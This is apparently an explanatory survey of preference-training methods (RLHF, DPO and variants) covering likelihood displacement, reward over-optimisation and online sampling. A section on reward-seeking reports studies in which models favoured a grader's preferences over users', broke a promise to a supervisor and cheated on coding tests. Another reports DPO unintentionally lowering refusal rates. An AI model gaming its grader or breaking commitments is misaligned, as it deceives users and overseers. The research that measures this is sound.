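Language has a similar asymmetry, because a policy chooses one token at a time. Suppose the toy responses have two tokens each, with A and B starting with "No" and C and D with "Yes". A reward model scores the finished response, but the policy must give "Yes" a probability of 0.74 before it has written the rest, and that probability depends on the rewards and reference probabilities of all four responses. Computing the implicit reward from a policy takes one logarithm, while finding the policy for a reward is a full reinforcement-learning problem. DPO's loss looks like that of a reward model, but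 DPO has to learn the policy, which is the more complicated of the two, directly from the judgments.

Suppose the reward model is restricted to a set of simple rewards, and the language model can represent the optimal policy for each of them. RLHF then provably gives the same policy as a direct likelihood fit that searches only those optimal policies. DPO searches all policies, including many that correspond to needlessly complicated rewards, so it needs more judgments to rule them out. If the true reward depends on just a few features of a response, RLHF can need far fewer judgments than DPO.

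This argument also assumes that training finds simple functions first, which neural networks often seem to do, for reasons that researchers still debate. Without that assumption, if a reward model and a language model can express equally many reward functions, a standard counting argument predicts that they need equally many judgments. RLHF's advantage should also disappear when the reward is no simpler than the policy, for example when responses are only a word or two long, or when there are enough judgments to determine the policy completely. RLHF therefore has the advantage when data are scarce and good responses are easier to recognise than to write.

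### When no single reward explains the preferences

Suppose a third of people rank three responses P, Q, R, another third rank them Q, R, P, and the rest rank them R, P, Q. Each person is consistent, but two thirds prefer P to Q, two thirds prefer Q to R, and two thirds prefer R to P. Under Bradley–Terry, each of those majorities implies a reward gap of log 2, or 0.69. The three gaps add up to 2.08, but the gaps around a cycle must add up to zero for any reward function, so no reward function fits all three majorities.

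If people judge each pair equally often, the best fit gives all three responses the same reward, and both RLHF and DPO leave the reference model unchanged. Otherwise, which response gets the highest reward depends on how often each pair is compared. If people compare P with Q ten times as often as they compare each of the other pairs, P's reward is 0.59 higher than Q's, and R's is halfway between. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that DPO has a unique solution for any given set of preferences and way of sampling pairs, but that the solution generally has no closed form.

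This failure affects both methods equally, since both fit the same Bradley–Terry loss to the same judgments. A loss based on average win rates, like IPO's, doesn't assume that a reward exists. Reinforcement learning can go further by replacing the reward model with one that takes two responses and predicts which one people will prefer, because such a model can represent cyclic preferences. Swamy and colleagues suggest this as a way to build better judges for training on fresh samples.

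## What goes wrong when each method is trained too hard?

Two methods with the same ideal solution can still fail in different ways, either before reaching it or after training past it. With contrastive losses, oddly, the loss can fall even as the preferred response becomes less likely.

### How both responses can lose probability

DPO can cause likelihood displacement, in which the preferred and rejected responses both lose probability. This can happen because the loss depends only on the implicit reward gap between them, so it still falls as long as the rejected response loses more.

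This can't happen in the original toy model, because each response had its own logit, and raising D's logit while lowering C's always makes D more likely. Real models share parameters between responses, so the toy model needs a shared parameter too. Suppose the prompt is a dangerous request. A complies, B changes the subject, C refuses curtly and D refuses politely, with rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3 as before. Each response keeps its own logit, and the model adds to it a multiple of a shared "firmness" parameter, which starts at 0. The multiple is −2 for A, 0 for B, 4 for C and 2 for D. The model can still represent any policy, including the target policy.

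Now train it on D over C with β = 1. The gap grows if D's own logit rises, if C's own logit falls, or if firmness falls, because firmness helps C more than D. The derivatives of the gap with respect to these three are 1, −1 and 2 − 4 = −2. A gradient step of size t therefore adds t to D's own logit, takes t from C's and takes 2t from firmness. The total changes in the logits are:

- A: −2 × (−2t) = 4t
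- B: 0
- C: 4 × (−2t) − t = −9t
- D: 2 × (−2t) + t = −3t

The gap grows by 6t, so it reaches its true value of 1 at t = 1/6.

| | A, complies | B, changes the subject | C, refuses curtly | D, refuses politely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| At a gap of 1 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The DPO loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.31, the value the target policy would give for this pair. But D has lost half its probability, compliance has become the most likely response by far, and the expected reward has dropped from 1 to 0.48. The model could have represented the target policy, but gradient descent found a different policy with the same log-probability gap between the two responses.

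### Why similar responses cause it

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, give a formula for when this happens. Write ∇_w and ∇_l for the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. After one small DPO step,

Δ log π(y_w|x) ≈ c (‖∇_w‖² − ∇_w · ∇_l)

Δ log π(y_l|x) ≈ c (∇_w · ∇_l − ‖∇_l‖²)

where c is the learning rate times βσ(−g). If the two gradients have nothing in common, their inner product is zero, and the chosen response rises while the rejected one falls. If they overlap, each response gets dragged along by the other's push. At the start of the toy run, ‖∇_w‖² is 4.34, ‖∇_l‖² is 15.34 and the inner product is 6.84, so D's log-probability changes by −2.50c and C's by −8.50c.

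Yuan and colleagues call this gradient entanglement. If the chosen response has the larger gradient, both responses can instead become more likely, which is a problem when the rejected one is dangerous.

In text, the gradients of the chosen and rejected answers can easily overlap. For example, two answers might differ in one word, "positive" or "negative", and then continue identically. DPO works as intended at the differing word. After that word, the loss pushes the probability of the same tokens up in the chosen answer and down in the rejected one, in almost the same context. If those tokens are less likely after the rejected word, the downward push has the larger gradient, and the chosen answer loses probability on each of them. Yuan and colleagues confirmed this pattern by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. The chosen answer gained probability when it was a single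 word, lost some when a short phrase followed the label, and lost more when a long phrase did.

Even when answers are a single word, training can make the preferred answer less likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained models on one prompt at a time, with one-token answers saying whether the model agreed with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, on average over ten prompts, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and "Maybe", "No" and "Never" were among the tokens that gained. Some falls were harmless. When they trained Llama to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the notable gains were in other spellings of yes.

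This happens because of how a model computes logits. Each token has a vector, and its logit is the inner product of that vector with the model's hidden state, the list of numbers that summarises the text so far. DPO moves the hidden state along the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". The subtraction removes much of what the two words share, presumably their negativity, and what remains may point towards "Yes". In the toy model, what remains is the difference in firmness. IPO, which also controls only the gap, produced similar results.

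For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score from the hidden states. If H_w and H_l are the sums of the hidden states over the tokens of each response, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) is

CHES = H_w · H_l − ‖H_w‖²

This has the same form as the condition on gradients. They ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES and ran DPO on groups of 512 from different parts of the ranking. The higher a group's score, the more the probability of its preferred responses fell, and in the lowest-scoring groups it rose. The edit distance between the two responses did not predict the fall. CHES partly measures length, because hidden states tend to have positive inner products with one another, so a long rejected response raises the score.

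### Training a model to refuse less

Razin and colleagues then tried ordinary safety training on Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most dangerous requests. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of such requests. A judge model ranked refusals above non-refusals, and a reward model broke ties. The researchers then ran DPO on the pairs.

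Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. Nothing in the training data encouraged the models to be more helpful, so the usual trade-off between safety and usefulness doesn't explain these drops.

Because the models already refused so often, both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. DPO therefore trained the models to prefer one refusal over another, as in the toy case. The refusal rate still dropped when Razin and colleagues trained only on these pairs, or only on pairs of two non-refusals.

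### When a falling likelihood is harmless

Some fall in the probability of preferred responses is unavoidable, even in a good run. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, point out that developers usually begin with SFT on the preferred responses, so that the reference model writes responses much like them. The average change in their log-probability is then roughly

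Σ π_ref(y|x) log [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] = −KL(π_ref ‖ π)

which is negative as soon as the model moves at all. In the toy case, going from the reference model to the target policy changes this average by −0.55, although the target policy is exactly where training should end. In their experiments, win rates first rose as the preferred responses lost probability and fell only later.

In *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026) trained speech models to prefer expert recordings to the models' own output. With β = 0.1, DPO lowered the log-probability of the recordings by 0.35 per token, while NCA, which also fits the level of the implicit rewards, raised it by 0.03. NCA's speech was also easier to understand. On one test set, a speech recogniser got 3.9% of the words wrong before training, 4.6% after DPO and under 3.8% after NCA. With β = 0.01, DPO's error rate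 rose to 29.8%, while NCA's barely changed. Across all their settings, though, intelligibility sometimes worsened when the expert recordings became more likely or improved when they became less likely.

Developers can easily track the log-probability of the chosen responses, but a fall in it is only a warning that something may be wrong. The effect on the model depends on which responses gain the probability that the chosen ones lose.

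### Remedies for likelihood displacement

The simplest remedy adds an SFT term, −λ log π(y_w|x), to the DPO loss. At the first step of the toy run, D rises if λ is above 0.29, and C rises as well if λ is above 0.62. The table gives the first change in each log-probability for a learning rate of 1.

| Loss on D over C, β = 1 | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +2.25 | +0.25 | −4.25 | −1.25 |
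| DPO with SFT term, λ = 0.5 | +0.17 | +0.02 | −0.83 | +0.92 |
| DPO with SFT term, λ = 1 | −1.91 | −0.21 | +2.59 | +3.09 |
| MaPPO, reward gap of ⅓ | −0.64 | −0.07 | +0.86 | +1.03 |

λ = 1 is the better setting here because it takes probability away from compliance. A developer who judged these losses by whether C falls would prefer λ = 0.5, but the target policy gives C more probability than the reference model does.

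DPO-Positive, from 2024, applies the correction only when it is needed. As Yuan and colleagues write it, the loss is

L = −log σ(g − λ max(0, log [π_ref(y_w|x)/π(y_w|x)]))

While the chosen response is at least as likely as it was under the reference model, the maximum is zero and the loss is the same as DPO's. Below that level, the extra term multiplies the push on the chosen response by 1 + λ/β. In the toy case, a λ above about 0.6 stops D's fall. But the penalty drops to zero as soon as D is back at 0.1, and DPO then lowers it again, so D hovers around its starting probability. C keeps falling, and most of the probability it loses still goes to A, because DPO-Positive doesn't control which other responses gain.

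Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on Reddit summaries with these losses. The probability of the chosen summaries fell under DPO and rose under DPO-Positive, RRHF and SLiC-HF. The last three explicitly reward the chosen summaries' likelihood.

In the refusal experiment, removing the pairs that caused the drop in refusals worked better than correcting the loss. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, and DPO then raised the refusal rate. Adding an SFT term and training on the full data also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less. The filter worked when it kept up to 15% of the pairs, but beyond that the refusal rate fell again, so at least 85% of the data had to be discarded. Starting with clearly different responses avoids discarding so much data, and DPO on a set of human-labelled responses from many models showed no displacement.

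If scores are available, the loss can go easy on close pairs instead of dropping them. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MaPPO*, multiply the rejected response's implicit reward by the reward gap Δ, on a scale from 0 to 1:

L = −log σ(s_w − Δ s_l)

When Δ = 1, this loss is DPO. When Δ is near 0, the rejected response has little effect, and the loss is SFT on the chosen response with a gradient that shrinks as the model learns that response. Dividing the toy rewards by 3 puts D's reward ⅓ above C's, and both refusals then gain probability while A loses it, as the last row of the table shows.

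In their example, a reward model scored two correct solutions to a word problem about a printer 0.95 and 0.91. DPO lowered the log-probability of the better one from −14.3 to −121.5, so the model would practically never generate it. MaPPO raised it to −10.4, but still lowered the log-probability of the other correct solution from −43.4 to −321.1. Most of that drop probably came from training on other pairs, since the direct push on this solution was only 4% as strong as the push on the better one.

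On Mistral-7B-Instruct, MaPPO scored 30.6 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 18.2 for DPO, and 18.4 on Arena-Hard, compared with 14.2. These are large differences, but MaPPO used a reward model's scores and DPO didn't. MaPPO also has a theoretical drawback. When Δ is below 1, the β log Z(x) terms no longer cancel, so DPO's derivation from the target policy doesn't apply to it.

*Cal-DPO* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) sets levels for both responses by adding two squared terms to a logistic loss. These pull the implicit reward of the chosen response towards ½ and that of the rejected one towards −½. In the toy case, D would end at 0.18 and C at 0.11. When a Zephyr model was trained on UltraFeedback, the implicit reward of the chosen responses sank below zero with DPO and stayed positive with Cal-DPO, which also did better on reasoning tests. The paper suggests using real rewards as the targets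 when they exist, but β log Z(x) has to be subtracted from them first, which is hard to do for real prompts. Without that step, a raw reward of 3 as D's target would require an impossible probability of 2.0.

### Over-optimising a reward model

RLHF fails differently, through the reward model's mistakes. The classic measurement is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the true, or "gold", reward. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the larger model's preference labels. They then optimised a language model against the smaller models and measured how the gold reward changed.

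The gold reward rose, peaked and fell, while the score that the language model was training on kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two simple curves fitted the gold reward:

best-of-n: R = d (a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R = d (a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model, and b is smaller for larger reward models. The first curve peaks at d = a/2b. For example, if a = 1 and b = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4. Since best-of-n has a divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, a developer would reach this peak with about 150 samples per prompt and do worse with more. Gao and colleagues fitted the curve on data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

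The fall in true reward after its peak suggests that the reward model's errors get worse in the region where optimisation takes the language model. Random noise alone wouldn't cause this fall. If the learned score were the true reward plus independent noise of equal variance, and both were normally distributed, half of every gain in the score would be a gain in true reward, so the true reward would never fall.

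More surprisingly, the KL penalty made training stop at a smaller divergence but didn't raise the gold reward at any given divergence, so stopping early would have worked as well. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings, since they left most PPO settings at their defaults.

They also found that more comparisons gave better results, without finding a clean rule for how much better. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

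√(min(log M, K))

The K part is the square-root law seen in RLHF runs. The log M part arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the data contain no information about the quality of any others. If quality follows a normal distribution, the best of 2M responses is about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the average, so 1,000 comparisons can support a gain of at most 3.9 standard deviations, and a million comparisons at most 5.4.

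Aouad and colleagues tested the rule by training reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. The rule explained 97 to 99% of the variation. It implies that the KL divergence a developer can allow grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling the divergence requires squaring that number. The researchers optimised by best-of-n and by tilting the starting policy towards high scores, so it is less certain how closely a PPO run follows the rule.

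### The same curve without a reward model

DPO also gets worse when trained too hard, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts with DPO, IPO and SLiC's hinge loss, using seven values of β for each. GPT-4 then compared the summaries with human ones. For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. The curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates well. Its error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but about the same as that of a quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence.

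With a low β, models often peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The 1-billion-parameter model began to get worse almost immediately, and the largest model was the most robust. IPO stayed closer to the reference model and over-optimised less than the other two methods, as expected from its finite target.

A developer can't see this decline in the usual training statistics. Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the share of pairs ordered correctly by the implicit reward was clearly related to the win rate. Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to responses missing from the data. They tested this explanation by training a small recurrent network on a single preference between two paths through a tree. Under all three losses, paths outside that pair gained substantial probability.

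Fresh samples don't remove the problem. In RRHF's online run the reward soared while the replies turned friendly and empty.

### Longer answers

Length is the best-known target of over-optimisation. Human judges and reward models often slightly favour longer answers, and training amplifies this preference. According to Rafailov and colleagues, earlier work found that DPO models' responses kept getting longer during training after their true win rate had stopped improving.

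The loss makes length easy to learn because the implicit reward is a sum over tokens. If training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.01, a 300-token response gains 3β and a 100-token response gains β. A model can therefore widen the reward gap in pairs where the longer response was preferred, without learning anything about content.

Rafailov and colleagues measured how much of the implicit reward length alone could explain, by fitting

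log [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] = γ |y| + error

to each model's own responses. Length explained more in smaller models, and more in models that a strong KL penalty had kept close to the reference. Their hypothesis is that a model with little capacity, or little room to move, picks up the simplest feature that separates winners from losers. If so, a strict KL penalty is no protection against length bias and may even concentrate learning on it.

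Adding a direct length penalty to DPO raised length-corrected win rates, although the ordinary loss did better at small divergences. The win rate still peaked and then fell with the penalty, so length seems to be only one of several shortcuts.

### What SFT copies and what it loses

SFT can't make its training examples less likely and has no reward model to exploit, but it imitates each example's flaws as well as its merits. If the best of four responses deserves a 6 out of 10, the loss still raises the probability of every token in it, including the mistakes. BART copying "click here" into its summaries was a small example of this. A contrastive loss can teach the model to avoid such a flaw if other responses lack it, but SFT on one response per prompt provides no such comparison.

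Training too hard also reduces the variety of responses. One way to measure variety is the exponential of a policy's entropy, which gives the number of equally likely responses that would be just as unpredictable. This number is 3.6 for the toy reference model and 3.5 for the target policy. One round of SFT on the best of four samples lowers it to 3.2, a second lowers it to 1.6, and a third leaves practically only D. That would be fine if D were right in every respect, but if D outscored C only because the score was noisy, the second and third rounds would make the error nearly irreversible, since the model would almost never write C again.

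SFT may do less damage than contrastive training in other respects. Najafi and Fyshe (2025), in *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, trained models of 135 million to 8 billion parameters for five passes through the same preference data with DPO, SimPO and their own loss, MMPO. They report that MMPO kept more of the models' general ability, as measured on ten tests of knowledge and reasoning, while reaching competitive or better win rates on AlpacaEval 2. It was also much less sensitive to β. They attribute this to an implicit form of preference optimisation, but the loss they print is

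L = −log(e^(u_w) + e^(u_l)) − log σ(u_w − u_l)

where u is a response's log-probability plus a constant from the reference model. Since log σ(u_w − u_l) equals u_w − log(e^(u_w) + e^(u_l)), everything cancels except −u_w. MMPO's gradient is therefore exactly that of SFT on the preferred response. The rejected response has no effect, and neither does β, which appears only in the constant. Read this way, the experiment is a comparison of SFT with DPO and SimPO over a long run, and SFT comes out of it rather well.

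### Learning what the grader wants

Over-optimisation usually means that a model has found particular responses that score higher than they deserve. Reinforcement learning could also teach a model the more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that, which *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that follows its developers' intentions whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

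Their test breaks that link by changing the model's beliefs about what the grader and users prefer. They fine-tune one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which OpenAI's grader rewards one coding style and users prefer the opposite. A second copy gets documents with the preferences reversed. Both copies then write code. If each copy tends to use the style that the grader rewards in its documents, the model is putting the grader's preference ahead of the users'. The documents have to cover users' preferences too, because otherwise a model might reasonably infer that users want whatever the grader rewards.

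Højmark and colleagues applied the test to four checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. The results changed comparatively little for conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so the later models weren't just better at absorbing documents.

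They then tested the model on a moral choice. It had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by breaking that promise.

| Checkpoint | Promise broken, grader said to reward finishing the task | Promise broken, grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each case the documents said that OpenAI's leadership had the opposite preference. The late checkpoint was the more honest of the two when it believed honesty would be rewarded, so an ordinary honesty test could have made it look like the better model. A second test, on falsifying regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same team, gives a blunter example that involves no invented documents. When a user asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number and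 stray text in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, the model answered 4.

These results come from one training run of one family of models, and most of the tasks were short. The trend was also weaker on two of the four main coding evaluations. However, the measurement passed a fair check on models from another laboratory. Redwood Research had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on coding tests, and that version shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original.

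Højmark and colleagues checked their method on models trained by SFT or reinforcement learning but did not test one trained with a contrastive loss, so their results don't show whether a long DPO run would follow the same trend. The SFT results do show that imitation can produce the behaviour if the examples contain it, because a model trained on examples of pleasing the grader later sided with the grader. DPO's pairs also record a judge's preferences, so a model could learn from them to base its answers on what the judge wants. With fixed pairs, however, the model is never rewarded for new ways of pleasing the judge that it discovers itself, so the pressure towards reward-seeking should be weaker. Running the same test on early and late checkpoints of a DPO run would show whether the trend appears there too.

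## Does RLHF do better because of its loss or because it samples new responses?

Comparing PPO with DPO can't show why one does better, because the two methods differ in more than their losses. PPO also trains on newly sampled responses and uses a separate reward model, while DPO usually does neither. To find out which difference matters, researchers change one at a time, most often by keeping DPO's loss and training on newly sampled responses.

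### DPO on fresh samples

In online DPO, the current model writes several responses to a prompt and a reward model scores them. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses become a new training pair, the model takes one DPO step, and then it writes new responses. Iterative DPO does the same in a few large rounds, with many training steps in each. Semi-online DPO lies between online and offline training. A copy of the model writes the responses, and that copy receives the current model's weights every s steps.

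In online training, the pairs change as the model improves. In the toy case, two samples from the reference model are C and D only 4% of the time, compared with 27% for two samples from the target policy. More of the comparisons in online training are therefore between responses that the model now writes.

The reward model's labels add no information about what people want, but newly sampled responses can still help a model that can't represent the target policy.

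In Gopalan and colleagues' one-parameter example, DPO at β = 1 reached an expected reward of 2.17 when each pair had the same number of judgments, compared with 2.42 for RLHF. If the pairs instead always come from the current model, and their labels still follow Bradley–Terry, training settles at probabilities of 0.63, 0.11 and 0.26 for the best, middle and worst responses, with an expected reward of 2.36. Sampling new responses therefore closes most of the gap without changing the DPO loss or making the labels more accurate.

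In most real runs of online DPO, the higher-scoring response is always labeled as preferred, so the labels don't follow the Bradley–Terry model. As in offline DPO with a single judgment per pair, no finite implicit reward gap then minimizes the loss, and online DPO can move past the target policy.

### Fresh samples and downward pushes

Tajwar and colleagues varied two things separately: whether the training responses are fresh, and whether the loss pushes some responses down.

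| | Loss only raises probabilities | Loss also lowers some |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed responses | SFT on preferred responses, reward-weighted regression | DPO, IPO |
| Fresh responses | Repeated best-of-n, repeated reward-weighted regression | PPO, online DPO |

The experiments used tasks with a known true reward. One task rewarded short responses, which the starting model rarely writes. Another rewarded responses close to the average length, which it writes often. The experiments varied how old the training responses were by having PPO sample between 64 and 256 responses at a time and train on 64 of them per update. With 256, the last update used responses sampled from the model as it was three updates earlier.

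Sampling in smaller batches raised the reward faster on the short-response task but made hardly any difference on the average-length task. The choice of loss also mattered more on the short-response task, where DPO clearly beat SFT on fixed data, than on the average-length task, where the two were about level.

Sampling new responses and lowering the probability of bad ones also work better together than either does alone. When good responses were rare, online DPO learned faster and ended with a better model than offline DPO, PPO or repeated reward-weighted regression. Tajwar and colleagues attribute this to sampling, which covers the responses the model might give, and to the contrastive loss, which extracts a strong, low-noise signal from each batch. These results suggest that PPO's loss is not what makes RLHF work, but the clearest evidence comes from tasks that reward only length. Fresh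 samples also helped a 1.4-billion-parameter model on AlpacaFarm, where the reward imitates human preferences.

PPO did about as well with eight updates on each sample as with one. Repeated best-of-n did better with a second update but did worse with many more. PPO's limit on each update protects it from stale samples, whereas an SFT loss pulls the model back towards the older version that generated them.

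### The same loss on old and new responses

The cleanest way to rule out the loss as the cause is to keep it the same. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran IPO both on fixed pairs and on pairs sampled from the current model, using four public datasets that covered summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and chat. A stronger preference model, used in place of human judges, compared each trained model's responses with those of a fixed baseline.

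Both versions improved and then over-optimised as the KL divergence from the starting model grew. At the same divergence, the online version generally had the higher win rate, and its peak was higher on all four datasets. The difference was larger for summarisation and helpfulness than for the other two datasets. Better tuning can't explain the online version's advantage, because its runs used one group of settings, while the offline results came from a search over many.

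Tang and colleagues then tested several explanations for the gap. Neither the narrower coverage of the fixed data nor the lower quality of its responses convincingly explained it. The gap remained with a loss closer to SFT and in larger models. Offline training did improve when they generated the fixed pairs with a model close to the starting one, which resembles the first stage of online training.

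They also found that the offline models' probabilities were better at identifying the preferred response in a pair, but the models' own responses were worse. Across runs, the two abilities were hardly correlated. Yuan and colleagues found a similar difference between RRHF and PPO. The accuracy of a model's implicit rewards is therefore a poor guide to the quality of its responses.

This experiment still changed both the responses and the source of their labels. The labels for the fixed pairs came from the recorded judgments, while those for the fresh pairs came from a separate preference model. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoided that problem by using the same source of scores for every method. An automatic checker scored answers to mathematics problems, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored responses to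 ordinary user requests. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO at several values of s, and with GRPO. In offline DPO, all the responses came from the starting model.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
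| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | – | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, s = 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

The first two columns give accuracy on mathematics, and the others give results on open-ended requests, judged by GPT-4o. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are corrected for length.

Fresh samples raised every score. The mathematics checker scores an answer the same way whoever wrote it, so more accurate scoring can't explain the extra five points on Math500. The responses needn't be very fresh on mathematics, where updating the copy every 100 steps worked as well as updating it at every step. On open-ended requests, though, training at s = 100 was too unstable to use. Tajwar and colleagues found that PPO did worse with slightly old samples, but they mostly measured how fast the reward rose, while Lanchantin and colleagues compared the best model from each run. Unlike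 a policy gradient, DPO's loss also doesn't require samples from the current model.

The choice between DPO and GRPO mattered much less. Their mathematics scores were within about a point of each other, with standard errors of about 1.2 points on Math500. On open-ended requests, online DPO scored higher on AlpacaEval 2 and GRPO scored higher on Arena-Hard, but online DPO scored higher on both when the judge was an older version of GPT-4.

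Lanchantin and colleagues also tried pairing every correct answer with every wrong one, and adding GRPO's loss to DPO's. Neither change made a substantial difference in mathematics. Adding an SFT term didn't help either, because the chosen responses had lost hardly any probability without it. Likelihood displacement therefore seems to have been a minor problem in these runs.

The comparison is imperfect because some runs updated the reference model along with the copy that wrote the responses, which lets the model drift further than a fixed reference would. Online training also had failures. On mathematics, the model's choice of next token became much less varied, and its answers could become extremely short when the reference model wasn't updated. On open-ended requests, responses grew longer because the reward model tended to give longer ones higher scores.

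### Is the reward model doing the work?

When the judgments come from people and no automatic checker exists, a trained model has to score newly sampled responses. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) argue in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* that this model is a key reason iterative DPO beats offline DPO.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model, treated its scores as the true reward, and used them to label dialogues from the HH dataset. They then trained a smaller language model, Pythia-2.8B, on those labels. Offline DPO used the labelled pairs directly. Iterative DPO first used the same 2.8-billion-parameter network to fit a second reward model to those pairs, then ran three rounds, each on a third of the prompts, with eight new responses per prompt.

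To isolate the reward model, Zhang and colleagues repeated the three rounds with implicit rewards as the judge. They also developed an offline method, DP3O (distilled preference probability policy optimisation), which uses the reward model without any new responses. Its loss is

L = −[α + (1 − α)p̂] log σ(g) − (1 − α)(1 − p̂) log σ(−g)

where p̂ is the reward model's probability that the chosen response is better, and g is the implicit reward gap. At α = 1 this is DPO, and at α = 0 it ignores the recorded winner and fits the reward model's gap, much like the KL version of RPO. Suppose the toy data contain one judgment for D over C and an accurate reward model, so p̂ is 0.73. The gap settles at 1 with α = 0 and at 1.86 with α = 0.5, but never settles with α = 1.

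The table gives win rates, averaged over comparisons with the starting model's responses and with the preferred responses in the dataset.

| Source of the labels | Fixed responses | Fresh responses, three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded preferences | 63.3 (DPO) | – |
| Implicit rewards, winner only | – | 66.8 |
| Reward model, winner only | – | 72.7 (iterative DPO) |
| Reward model, probabilities | 68.0 (DP3O) | 74.3 |

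When both methods use fresh responses, a separate reward model scores 5.9 points higher than implicit rewards. DP3O closes half the gap between offline and iterative DPO without sampling any responses. It takes 1.55 hours, compared with 2.67 for iterative DPO and 0.92 for offline DPO.

But the reward model explains only part of the improvement. Both entries in the last row use the reward model's probabilities, and fresh responses still add 6.3 points. In this experiment, fresh responses and a separate judge contributed about equally. Zhang and colleagues describe DP3O as comparable to iterative DPO, which understates a difference of nearly five points.

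Sampling new responses helps only if the reward model that labels them is accurate enough. When Zhang and colleagues reversed 30% of the training labels, iterative DPO's win rate fell to 54.4, below DP3O's 59.6 but still above DPO's 49.1. With 45% reversed, the labels were almost random, and iterative DPO's win rate fell from 19.3 after the first round to 11.3 after the third, while DPO's was 37.6. An inaccurate reward model labels every new batch, so its mistakes accumulate from round to round, while offline DPO trains on the wrong labels only once.

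### Why a separate judge learns more

The reward model is more accurate than DPO's implicit reward, which is odd because both started from the same network and were trained on the same pairs. Swamy and colleagues used Reddit summaries to compare an ordinary reward model, which gives one score to the whole summary, with a version that adds up a log-probability for every token and with DPO's implicit reward, which also uses a reference model. Accuracy on held-out judgments was highest for the first and lowest for the third. The more accurate versions were also better at picking the best of many new summaries.

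Zhang and colleagues trained a DPO model and a reward model on randomly assigned labels. DPO memorised the labels almost perfectly, while the reward model's loss stayed at the level of guessing. They interpret this as a difference in capacity, because the final layer of their 1.4-billion-parameter model needs about 2,000 parameters to output a single score and 103 million to predict tokens. A network of that size could probably memorise the labels through its other layers if it trained for long enough, so the test is weaker evidence that a reward model can't fit noise at all than that DPO fits it faster.

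More broadly, Swamy and colleagues argue that judging a summary is easier to learn than writing one, so training a reward model makes better use of the same judgments than offline DPO does.

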